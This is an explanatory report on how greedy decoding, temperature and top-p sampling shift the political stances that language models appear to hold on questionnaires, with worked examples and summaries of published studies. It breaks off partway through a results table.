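# How Top-p Sampling and Other Decoding Choices Change the Political Stance a Language Model Reports

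## How a model's probabilities become a reported opinion

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. When asked whether the rich are too highly taxed, it assigns some probability to answers that agree, some to answers that disagree and some to answers that take no side. A step called decoding picks the one answer the user sees. The software may always take the most likely word, for instance, or draw at random from the more likely ones, which is roughly what top-p sampling does. Researchers who give political questionnaires to language models have used many decoding rules, and their findings conflict on how much the rule matters.

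In this report, an opinion statement is a sentence on a contested question that the model has to agree or disagree with. A stance is whether an answer is for the statement, against it or neither.

### From scores to words

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

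$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(s_u)}$$

Here $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of scores for the next position. This goes on until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is a product with one factor per token, each conditional on everything before it:

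$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The stance often comes early in an answer to a political question, so one randomly sampled token near the start can determine the stance of several paragraphs. If an answer opens with "I disagree", the model conditions every later token on that opening, and the rest will usually be a case against the statement.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, and temperature, a positive number $t$, changes those probabilities beforehand by dividing the scores:

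$$P_t(v)=\frac{\exp(s_v/t)}{\sum_{u}\exp(s_u/t)}$$

A temperature of $t=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and as $t$ approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

Two further rules cut off the unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Write $V^{(p)}$ for that set, the nucleus; then

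$$\sum_{v\in V^{(p)}}P(v)\ \ge\ p,\qquad P'(v)=\begin{cases}P(v)\big/\sum_{u\in V^{(p)}}P(u) & \text{if } v\in V^{(p)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second formula rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to one. Top-k rescales the probabilities of its $k$ tokens in the same way.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate decoding with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Putting those scores through the formulas gives these chances of selection:

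| Decoding rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, t = 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Sampling, t = 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Sampling, t = 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 2, t = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, t = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model's scores are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature never reduces an option's probability to exactly zero, but the two truncating rules do.

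Top-k and top-p give the same result in this example only because of the numbers chosen. A fixed $k$ always keeps the same number of tokens, while the top-p nucleus grows when the model's probabilities are spread over hundreds of reasonable words and shrinks when they are concentrated on one. When a developer sets both temperature and top-p, the order in which they are applied also matters. Ji and colleagues define the nucleus on the model's own probabilities and apply temperature inside it. Some software applies temperature first and computes the nucleus on the altered distribution, so a low temperature shrinks the nucleus. Two studies that report the same temperature and top-p may therefore have sampled from different sets of tokens.

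### The problem top-p was meant to solve

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* for stories and similar open-ended text. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding rules, using GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Rules that favor the most probable text produced repetition. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages. The repetition continues because the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs.

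Sampling from the full distribution left loops in only 0.22% of passages but produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together carry enough probability that sampling picks one fairly often. The odd word then becomes context for the next, and the passage drifts. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, reflects this effect: human text scored 12.38, greedy text 1.50 and fully sampled text 22.73. Top-p with $p=0.95$ came close to human text on both measures, with a perplexity of 13.13 and loops in 0.36% of passages.

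Top-p was designed to prevent problems in long text, such as loops and stray tokens that derail what follows. A one-word answer to a questionnaire is too short for either. In a long story, most low-probability words do not fit, but the less likely answer to an opinion statement may be a coherent "agree". Top-p selects tokens by probability alone, so it can remove a minority answer as well as nonsense.

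### The questionnaires

Most of the opinion statements in this literature come from four instruments. One is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives the respondent a score from −10 to +10 on each of two axes, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian.

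Voting-advice applications let voters respond to a list of policy proposals and see which parties answered most similarly. For *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 of these proposals from seven European countries.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people about their values and beliefs since 1981. The survey covers 55 countries, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), and interviewers record most answers as a number from 1 to 10.

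Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research polls (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023). Researchers can use it to compare a model's answers with those of the US public, or of 60 demographic groups within it.

The effect of one stray answer depends on the questionnaire. On a voting-advice questionnaire, one flipped answer changes the match with each party by one statement. The effect is harder to work out for the Political Compass because its scoring function is not public, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the function by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores. In their reconstruction,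 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Moving a single economic answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer shifts the social score by 0.47.

According to Debevc and colleagues, a respondent who picked options at random would get scores centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single run of the test can therefore place a model left or right of centre by chance. Averaging over many runs removes this effect, but random answers then average out to the exact centre of the compass. For this reason, they warn that a score near the origin does not prove that a model is centrist.

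### Three ways to extract an answer

Most studies use forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick from fixed options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, and 10 of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. Eight of the 12 did not report their generation settings, and the results in six of those eight were very likely based on one response per statement, generated at a non-zero default temperature. If so, each response was a single random draw, and the results don't show how much the answers could vary between draws.

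Researchers can also let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label each written response as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 200 responses that humans also labelled, GPT-4's labels matched theirs in 99% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Written answers are closer to ordinary use and can differ from forced-choice answers. Decoding settings also have more opportunities to affect written answers, because the model chooses many more tokens.

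Researchers can also skip decoding and read the probabilities directly. Santurkar and colleagues present the options as letters, take the log probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, exponentiate these values and rescale them to sum to one. They call the result the model's opinion distribution. They exclude the "refused" option and measure it separately. The method is exact and needs only one pass through the model, but the rescaling can hide how much probability fell outside the listed options. Suppose the letters A to D receive 10%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the other 80% goes to tokens that would begin a different reply, such as "As an AI". The opinion distribution would be 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, even though the model would most likely not have answered with a letter.

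Debevc and colleagues apply the same idea to the Political Compass. They compute the expected score from the model's probabilities over the four options, so the score doesn't depend on a random draw.

### What "the model's stance" can refer to

These procedures do not all estimate the same thing. The term "a model's stance" is used for at least three quantities, and papers often switch between them.

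The modal answer is the option with the highest probability. Greedy decoding returns it when the answer is one token long, but only approximates the most probable text when the answer is longer. Libovický notes that even the most probable text may be atypical, because the probability is spread over many similar wordings.

The model's full answer distribution is the set of probabilities over all the options before temperature or truncation alters them. Most of that probability can be on the opposite side from the modal answer. For example, if a model gives 30% to "strongly agree", 30% to "agree" and 40% to "disagree", the modal answer is "disagree" even though 60% of the probability is for the statement.

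The distribution of answers that users see depends on the deployed product's temperature and top-p value, the provider's instructions before the conversation, and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. For a one-token answer to a fixed prompt, this distribution equals the model's full next-token distribution at temperature 1 with no truncation. As the temperature falls towards zero, it concentrates on the most probable answer. The usual way to estimate the distribution is to sample many answers, each in a fresh conversation, and count how many are for, against and neither. Those shares are the stance distribution for that prompt and decoding setting.

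A model's distribution of answers can be stable even when individual draws vary. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested a language model as a voting adviser by having it recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the whole exercise. In the second run, 85% of respondents got the same party again, and the parties' overall shares were practically identical. This is reassuring for the study's own question, whether the model favours certain parties, but less so for the other 15% of respondents, whose advice changed although nothing about them had. A 62-item questionnaire also has far fewer answers over which such random changes can cancel out.

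Published studies differ in which quantity they measure. Libovický's overview lists 25 earlier studies that gave standardised surveys to language models. Five read the probabilities directly, three decoded greedily, seven took a single sample, and eight took between 5 and 100 samples. Of the remaining two, one looked at the ten most likely tokens and the other did not specify its method.

Each choice has a rationale. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make responses deterministic. They also argue that post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and prefer certain answers, specifies default positions, which makes it somewhat meaningful to look for them. Libovický treats each sampled conversation as comparable to one human respondent, so the spread of answers is part of the result. Someone worried about political influence on the public will care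 most about what users read. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) ask every Political Compass item four times at temperature 0.5, in independent calls. They avoid the dispute by describing the outcome as a measured placement, without claiming to have found a model's "true" politics.

Providers of many recent commercial models restrict which sampling settings developers can change. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and says that some values return an error. According to a compatibility table in the OpenAI developer-forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, generally accept no sampling settings, and GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only with its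 reasoning switched off. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes the error message a developer got after requesting a temperature of 0.1, which stated that the model supported only the default value of 1. An outside researcher cannot get a greedy answer from a model with that restriction or vary $p$, but can still ask the same question many times and count the answers.

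## What top-p does to an agree-or-disagree answer

Suppose a model must respond to the statement "the rich are too highly taxed" by choosing one of four options, each labelled with a single letter, so that its answer is one token long. The model gives "strongly agree" a probability of 25%, "agree" 30%, "disagree" 35% and "strongly disagree" 10%. These numbers are invented but plausible. The model leans slightly towards agreement, which is split between two options of similar probability.

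Greedy decoding answers "disagree" every time, although 55% of unrestricted draws agree, because the agreement is split between two options.

### Lowering p step by step

The options, from most to least likely, are "disagree" at 35%, "agree" at 30%, "strongly agree" at 25% and "strongly disagree" at 10%, so the running totals are 35%, 65%, 90% and 100%.

At $p=0.85$ the first two options fall short, so top-p keeps three, which sum to 0.90, and rescales them:

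$$\frac{0.35}{0.90}=38.9\%,\qquad \frac{0.30}{0.90}=33.3\%,\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.90}=27.8\%.$$

Agreement rises to 61.1% because the option removed was a disagreeing one. At $p=0.6$, only the two most likely options remain. "Disagree" gets $0.35/0.65=53.8\%$ and "agree" gets $0.30/0.65=46.2\%$, so the majority answer is now "disagree". At $p=0.3$, "disagree" reaches the threshold alone, so every sampled answer is "disagree".

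The last column of the table gives the average score on a scale from +2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree", with no zero.

| p | Options kept | Total kept | Agree | Disagree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 100% | 55.0% | 45.0% | +0.25 |
| 0.85 | disagree, agree, strongly agree | 90% | 61.1% | 38.9% | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | disagree, agree | 65% | 46.2% | 53.8% | −0.08 |
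| 0.3 | disagree | 35% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |

As $p$ falls, agreement rises, then drops below its starting level, and finally reaches zero. A researcher who compared only $p=1$ with $p=0.85$ would conclude that top-p makes this model more favourable to the statement, while one who compared only $p=1$ with $p=0.6$ would conclude the opposite. Each conclusion would be correct for the two settings compared, but neither would hold for top-p in general.

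Agreement also changes in jumps. It is 61.1% for every $p$ from just above 0.65 up to 0.90, but moving $p$ from 0.66 to 0.64 lowers it by 15 points. A small change in the model's probabilities can cause the same jump. If $p$ is exactly 0.65 and a slight rewording of the prompt moves a tenth of a percentage point from "agree" to "strongly agree", the two most likely options sum to 64.9%. Top-p then keeps a third option, and agreement rises from 46% to 61%.

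### Adding temperature

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual order as temperature first, then top-p. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, which is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling. The squares are 0.1225, 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.01, which sum to 0.285. Dividing by that sum gives "disagree" 43.0%, "agree" 31.6%, "strongly agree" 21.9% and "strongly disagree" 3.5%.

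Lowering the temperature to 0.5 barely changes the split by itself. Agreement is 53.5%, close to the original 55%, and the majority changes sides only below a temperature of about 0.35. Top-p at $p=0.7$ without a temperature adjustment doesn't change the majority either; it keeps three options and gives 61% agreement. Using both settings makes disagreement the majority. At temperature 0.5, the top two options sum to 74.6%, which exceeds 0.7, so top-p removes "strongly agree", leaving "disagree" with $0.1225/0.2125=57.6\%$ of the draws.

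The table shows the share of draws that agree when temperature comes first.

| Temperature | p = 1 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 64% | 64% | 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% | 61% | 46% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 55% | 42% | 42% | 0% |

Without truncation, temperature hardly matters in this example. At $p=0.6$, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves agreement from 46% to 64%, because the distribution is flatter and top-p must keep a third option to reach the threshold. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that temperature never changes the order of the options. It therefore affects how many options top-p keeps, but not which one it drops first.

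Ji and colleagues use the reverse order. With temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.7, this gives 55.5% agreement instead of 42%, so the order alone determines which side has the majority in this case.

### Rules that hold for any set of probabilities

Top-p always keeps the most likely answer and can only raise its share. It drops the rarest option first, so when each stance has one option, the rarest stance is the first to go. When a stance is spread over several options, the larger side can lose more. In the four-option example, agreement loses "strongly agree" while "disagree" is still kept.

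Top-p preserves the proportions among the options it keeps. The ratio of "disagree" to "agree" is 35 to 30 at every setting of $p$ that keeps both. Temperature, by contrast, changes the proportions among all the options.

When the probability of the most likely answer is at least $p$, top-p sampling always picks that answer, just as greedy decoding does. A model that puts 96% on "disagree" will disagree in every draw at $p=0.95$. From these draws, a researcher can't tell whether the model's probability of disagreeing is 96% or 100%, no matter how many they take.

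Sampling at any temperature above zero leaves every stance some probability, while top-p can remove one entirely. This difference has little practical effect at very low temperatures. At 0.1, "strongly disagree" keeps about three chances in a million, too few for it to appear in an ordinary study. The difference matters at moderate settings, where a temperature of 0.5 gives that option 3.5% of the draws and $p=0.85$ removes it.

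*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a cut-off in theory. It proves that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a probability above zero in the kind of text the model is trained to imitate. However, the threshold also discards some tokens that could occur in that text, and on a four-option questionnaire every discarded option is one of these.

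There is also a limit on how much damage top-p can do to a one-token answer. Khanbayov and Kurban start from the fact that top-p, top-k and most related rules keep the top of the same sorted list, so the narrower of any two such rules keeps a subset of what the wider one keeps. Write $Z_A$ for the total probability that the narrower rule keeps and $Z_B$ for the total that the wider one keeps. The largest difference that the two rules can make to the chance of any outcome is

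$$1-\frac{Z_A}{Z_B}.$$

This is because sampling from the narrower set is equivalent to sampling from the wider set and redrawing whenever the result falls outside the narrower one. The two rules therefore differ only when a redraw is needed.

For unrestricted sampling $Z_B$ is 1, and top-p always keeps at least $p$ of the probability, so top-p can move the share of any stance by at most $1-p$. That is 5 percentage points at $p=0.95$ and 10 at $p=0.9$. In the example, $p=0.85$ keeps 90% of the probability, so the limit is 10 points, and agreement moves by 6. Greedy decoding keeps only the 35% on "disagree", so the limit is 65 points, and agreement moves by 55. For one-letter answers at temperature 1, then, comparing $p=0.95$ with no truncation should show small effects on each statement, while comparing either one with greedy decoding may show very large effects. When temperature is applied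 first, the same limit holds relative to the temperature-adjusted distribution.

### When the options are words

Many questionnaires ask the model to write the option out, and "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" begin with the same word. If the four probabilities stay the same and "strongly", "agree" and "disagree" are one token each, the first token is "disagree" with a probability of 35%, "strongly" with 35% (25% for "strongly agree" plus 10% for "strongly disagree") or "agree" with 30%. After "strongly", the model continues with "agree" in 71.4% of cases and "disagree" in 28.6%.

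At $p=0.85$, top-p keeps all three first tokens and both continuations, so agreement stays at 55%, compared with 61% when the model answered with letters. At $p=0.6$, "disagree" and "strongly" together reach the threshold for the first token, so plain "agree" disappears. After "strongly", the token "agree" reaches the threshold by itself, so "strongly disagree" disappears too. Half the draws are now "disagree" and half are "strongly agree". The model looks polarised, although plain "agree", which top-p removed first, was the second most popular of the four options.

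Under greedy decoding, "disagree" and "strongly" are tied. Ji and colleagues note that the software may break ties arbitrarily, while Khanbayov and Kurban's definition selects whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. The greedy answer is then "disagree" if "disagree" comes first and "strongly agree" if "strongly" does. An exact tie is unlikely, but a near-tie can cause a similar problem. If "strongly" were slightly more probable, greedy decoding would return "strongly agree", which has only 25% of the probability, even though "disagree" has nearly 35%.

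### Written answers

Suppose a model replying in free text starts with "As" 55% of the time and goes on to give a balanced answer, such as "As an AI, I don't take sides." It starts with "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 15% of the time, then argues for that side. Among the answers that take a side, 67% agree with the statement.

At $p=0.8$, "As" and "Yes" together have 85% of the probability, so top-p sampling excludes "No". Balanced replies rise to 64.7%, agreeing replies rise to 35.3%, and disagreeing replies fall to zero. Someone who read a thousand of these replies would reasonably conclude that the model never opposes the statement. At $p=0.5$, "As" alone reaches the threshold, so every reply is balanced and the model appears perfectly neutral.

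Milder settings can also remove "No" when combined. Top-p at 0.9 alone keeps all three openings. A temperature of 0.7 alone also keeps all three and leaves "No" with about 10%. When the temperature is applied first and then top-p at 0.9, "No" is removed because "As" and "Yes" sum to 90.1%, just enough to reach the threshold.

The example gives each stance only one possible opening, so top-p removes a stance more easily there than in most real cases. A model can also begin with "As" and oppose the statement two sentences later, so opposition can still appear in the answers after top-p cuts "No" from the first position. Whether a minority stance survives depends on how many wordings express it and how likely each one is at the point where it branches off.

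Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, measured something similar outside politics. They gave language models sentence openings that can be read in two ways, such as "The employees understood the contract". The contract may be what the employees understood, or it may be the subject of a new clause ("would be changed very soon"). They generated 100 completions for each of 20 openings and used a parser to sort them by reading. Under unrestricted sampling, 27% of completions from the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, followed the less common reading. The share fell to 24% at $p=0.9$, 23% at $p=0.75$ and 22% at $p=0.6$. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 without top-p gave 23%.

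The minority reading became less common, as expected from the arithmetic, but it was far from disappearing. This is probably because many different words can follow "the contract" under either reading, and truncation removes some words from both groups. A stance that depends on one word, like "No" in the example above, disappears if truncation removes that word.

### Truncating tokens and truncating answers

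Top-p removes the least likely tokens at each position, not the least likely answers, so it can turn a majority of "agree" answers into a majority of "disagree" answers, or the reverse.

Suppose the model gives no balanced replies and opens with "No" 55% of the time and "Yes" 45% of the time. After "Yes", it always finishes the same way. After "No", it uses one wording 60% of the time and each of four others 10% of the time. The probabilities of the complete answers are therefore 45% for the "Yes" answer, 33% for the most common "No" answer, and 5.5% for each of the other four.

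Ordinary top-p at $p=0.6$ keeps both openings, since "No" alone has only 55% of the probability. After "No", it keeps only the most likely wording. The sampled answers are still 55% "No" and 45% "Yes", the same split as before truncation. Applying the threshold to complete answers instead keeps the "Yes" answer and the most likely "No" answer, which together have 78% of the probability. The other four answers drop out, and rescaling gives 57.7% "Yes" and 42.3% "No".

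The two procedures remove exactly the same four answers. They differ because ordinary top-p rescales after every token and the second procedure rescales once at the end. Let $Z_i$ be the total probability of the nucleus at position $i$. If an answer survives top-p, its new probability is

$$P'(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_n}.$$

An answer's probability rises more when top-p cuts more probability from the alternatives to its tokens. The most likely "No" answer includes a position where top-p kept only 60% of the probability, so it rises from 33% to $0.33/0.6=55\%$. Top-p cuts nothing along the "Yes" answer, which stays at 45%. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call this effect local normalization distortion.

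In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) proved that the two procedures can rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, as happens here. They also proved that the gap between the resulting distributions can grow in proportion to the length of the text, by at most $\log(1/p)$ per token, so a $p$ close to 1 keeps it small. Exact rescaling over complete texts is impractical because it needs a sum over every text the model could write, so they approximated it for open Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, varying $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99. In most configurations, the resulting text was less like human writing than text from ordinary top-p, so the distortion seems to be part of why top-p works for prose.

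Token-by-token truncation also has an advantage for measuring a stance. In the example, it preserved the 55 to 45 split because both openings survived and nothing after the opening could change the side. Truncating complete answers reduced the share of "No" because "No" had more than one wording. But token-by-token truncation still distorts the split when one side's opening falls outside the nucleus.

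In the same example, greedy decoding picks "No" and then the most probable wording to follow it. The resulting answer has a probability of 33%, while the most probable complete answer is the "Yes" one, at 45%.

Temperature can also be applied either at each token or to complete answers, with different results. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers built from the tokens a and b. The model starts with a 60% of the time and then continues with a 90% of the time. If it starts with b, both continuations are equally likely. If a opens an answer against some statement and b opens one in favour, 40% of the answers are in favour. Applying a temperature of 0.5 at each token reduces that share to 30.8%, while squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling once reduces it to 21.3%. The first method adjusts the first token using only the probabilities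 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the second also penalises b because no complete answer that begins with b is very likely. *Power-SMC* (2026) likewise explains the difference by the rescaling, which is done at every token in the first method and once over complete texts in the second.

These papers on sharpening come from research on getting better answers to reasoning problems, where it makes sense to favour a line of argument with one very likely ending. But an opinion isn't better because people word it in only one way. If supporters of a tax phrase their case in twenty ways and opponents repeat one slogan, the slogan can be the most likely single text even when supporters outnumber opponents.

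Answer length also matters, because the limit of $1-p$ for one-letter answers doesn't hold for answers with many tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban compared pairs of truncation rules at temperature 1 on grade-school mathematics problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They ran each pair with shared randomness, so the texts stayed identical until a draw landed on a token that only one rule allowed. They calculated that top-p at 0.98 and top-p at 0.99 would diverge within 256 tokens in 44% of cases. They also compared top-p at 0.95 with min-p, which here kept every token at least a twentieth as likely as the most likely one. In that comparison, 73% of the pairs of texts had diverged by 256 tokens and 93.5% by 1,024.

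However, accuracy hardly changed. Across eight pairs of settings, the gap in accuracy was never more than 2.4% of the estimated probability of diverging. Different wording mostly led to the same result. Results on mathematics may understate how much decoding matters elsewhere, because different lines of working can reach the same correct answer. A reply that opens with "Yes" and one that opens with "No" have no comparable reason to converge. Only direct measurement can show how often decoding changes which side a written political answer takes.

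### One stance in several phrasings

Greedy decoding chose "disagree" in the first example because agreement was split over two options. The same can happen without fixed options, when a model can express one stance in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice tasks. Strings such as "computer" and "PC" can stand for the same concept but share a fixed amount of probability, so the right answer can get a lower probability than a wrong answer with only one common name.

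A model might begin its reply with "Agree" in 40% of cases, "Disagree" in 22%, "No" in 20% and "Wrong" in 18%, so 60% of its replies oppose the statement. Greedy decoding always returns "Agree". Top-p sampling at $p=0.8$ keeps "Agree", "Disagree" and "No", which results in 48.8% agreement. At $p=0.6$ it keeps only "Agree" and "Disagree", which raises agreement to 64.5%, and at $p=0.4$ every answer agrees. Top-p removes only opposing answers in this example because each opposing wording is less likely than "Agree".

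*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the size of the problem. For each listed option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of competition is

$$\sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell)-P(\ell)\bigr).$$

If the listed options are "Agree" and "Disagree", the sum here is $0.60-0.22=0.38$, all of it from the opposing side. The same paper gives a simple check. Competition between phrasings can't change the winner if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here 38% lies outside and the gap is 18 points, so competition could change the winner, and adding up the phrasings does reverse the result. A model with 60% on "Agree", 30% on "Disagree" and 10% elsewhere would pass the check, because 10% is less than the 30-point gap.

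The check ensures only that the leading stance stays in the lead. Top-p can still drop rarer phrasings, and each stance's share of the answers can still be wrong. A researcher with access to the probabilities can add up those of all the phrasings of each stance before decoding. Without that access, unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 approaches the same shares as the number of samples grows, provided the researcher sorts the answers by stance rather than wording. Grouping the answers after top-p sampling can't restore phrasings that top-p has already removed.

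### How often a single token survives

All of these effects depend on how many tokens the nucleus holds at the positions that decide the stance. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) measured nucleus size in longer text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on short stories, generated replies to 100 story prompts at values of $p$ from 0.3 to 0.95, and recorded the size of the nucleus at every step. They were surprised to find that it often held just one token, even at the higher values, which made top-p sampling equivalent to greedy decoding for much of the text. At every setting, the nucleus also frequently held fewer than 1,000 tokens, less than 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

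That result comes from GPT-2, which was weak by current standards and was writing fiction, but the arithmetic behind it still applies. Wherever one token's probability reaches $p$, top-p sampling always picks that token. A 200-word reply may therefore contain only a few positions where chance can affect the stance, and there may be none if the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to an opinion statement.

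## Thirty sampled answers per statement: estimating a stance from European voting questionnaires

Ceron and colleagues sampled 30 answers to every prompt to estimate models' stances on the 239 proposals they had collected from voting-advice questionnaires. They excluded statements on which a model's answers varied too much to count as an opinion. They chose top-p sampling to capture the distribution of the model's stances.

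### Statements, prompts and models

The questionnaires come from parliamentary elections between 2021 and 2023 in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. Most statements are concrete policy proposals, such as "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily." In most of these countries, the parties answered the same questionnaire themselves, so researchers can compare a model's answers with each party's without first deciding which answer is left-wing.

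Ceron and colleagues added five variants of each statement: three paraphrases generated by ChatGPT, and a negation and an opposite written by native speakers. For "Taxes should be increased for top earners", the negation might be "Taxes should not be increased for top earners" and the opposite "Taxes should be reduced for top earners". With the originals, this made 1,434 statements, all given to the models in English translation. The researchers put each statement into six prompt templates and used both orders of the two answer labels, which gave 17,208 prompts per model. At 30 draws per prompt, each model produced more than half a million answers.

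Some templates asked the model whether it agreed or disagreed, and others told it to classify the statement, for instance as "favorable" or "detrimental" to society. None offered a neutral option. In a pilot with the open models, the researchers tried 14 templates and kept those that most often produced answers that clearly took a side, so the results show how these models answer under some pressure to choose.

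The six models were Mistral-7B, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, and Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All are now several generations old, so their scores are no guide to current systems.

Every model used top-p sampling. Ceron and colleagues' appendix on modelling lists the software versions and graphics cards but gives neither $p$ nor the temperature. They varied the prompts and drew repeated answers, but all under one decoding setting. Without a greedy run or several values of $p$ to compare, their study can't show how top-p changed the answers.

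### When 30 answers count as a stance

The researchers labeled each answer positive or negative and used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result could have differed by chance. They drew 30 answers at random from the 30 collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers could appear more than once and others not at all. They recorded the share of positive answers and repeated the process 1,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these shares.

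A stance counted as reliable only if the interval excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. An interval from 30 answers is too wide to fit between those numbers, so it had to lie entirely above 0.55 or entirely below 0.45. This required roughly 22 of the 30 answers to agree. With 22 positive answers, the share is 0.73 and the interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.89. With 21, the interval starts at about 0.54, so the stance does not count as reliable.

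This rule rarely finds a leaning where there is none. If a model is equally likely to answer either way, 22 or more of its 30 answers fall on the same side only 1.6% of the time. However, the rule misses many moderate leanings. A model with a 60% chance of taking one side in each answer passes only 9% of the time. At 70% it passes 43% of the time, and at 80% it passes 87% of the time. When a statement fails, the model may be evenly split on it, or it may have a leaning that 30 answers were too few to establish.

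Llama-2-70B passed this sampling test on more than 80% of the statements, while Mistral-7B and Flan-T5 passed on only about 40%. A study that took one answer per statement would often have recorded the less common side for those two models.

Greedy decoding would probably have picked the same side as the majority of draws on nearly all the statements that passed, because when the answer is one of two single-token labels, sampling returns the more likely label more often. But greedy decoding gives the same output whether a model leans 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, and repeated draws distinguish the two cases.

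The paper doesn't report its temperature or top-p settings, so the pass rates are hard to translate into probabilities. With two single-token labels, top-p either keeps both, which leaves the split unchanged, or removes the less likely one, which makes the answers unanimous. If $p$ was 0.8 or higher, this mostly affected statements that would have passed anyway. Temperature could have mattered much more, because it can make the same model look hesitant or firm. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 70 to 30 split into 84 to 16, which raises the chance of passing from 43% to 97%.

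### Paraphrases, negations and swapped labels

Thirty matching answers to one prompt show only that the model answers that prompt consistently. Ceron and colleagues also compared the majority answers across versions of the same statement. As a benchmark, they had six students answer 50 statements, each in four versions: the original wording, one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite.

The first three numeric columns give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when two sets of answers always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. A consistent respondent should score near 1 on paraphrases and near −1 on negations and opposites, where the answers should flip. The last column gives the number of statements, out of 239, on which a model took the same side under all six templates.

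| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same side in all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 137 |
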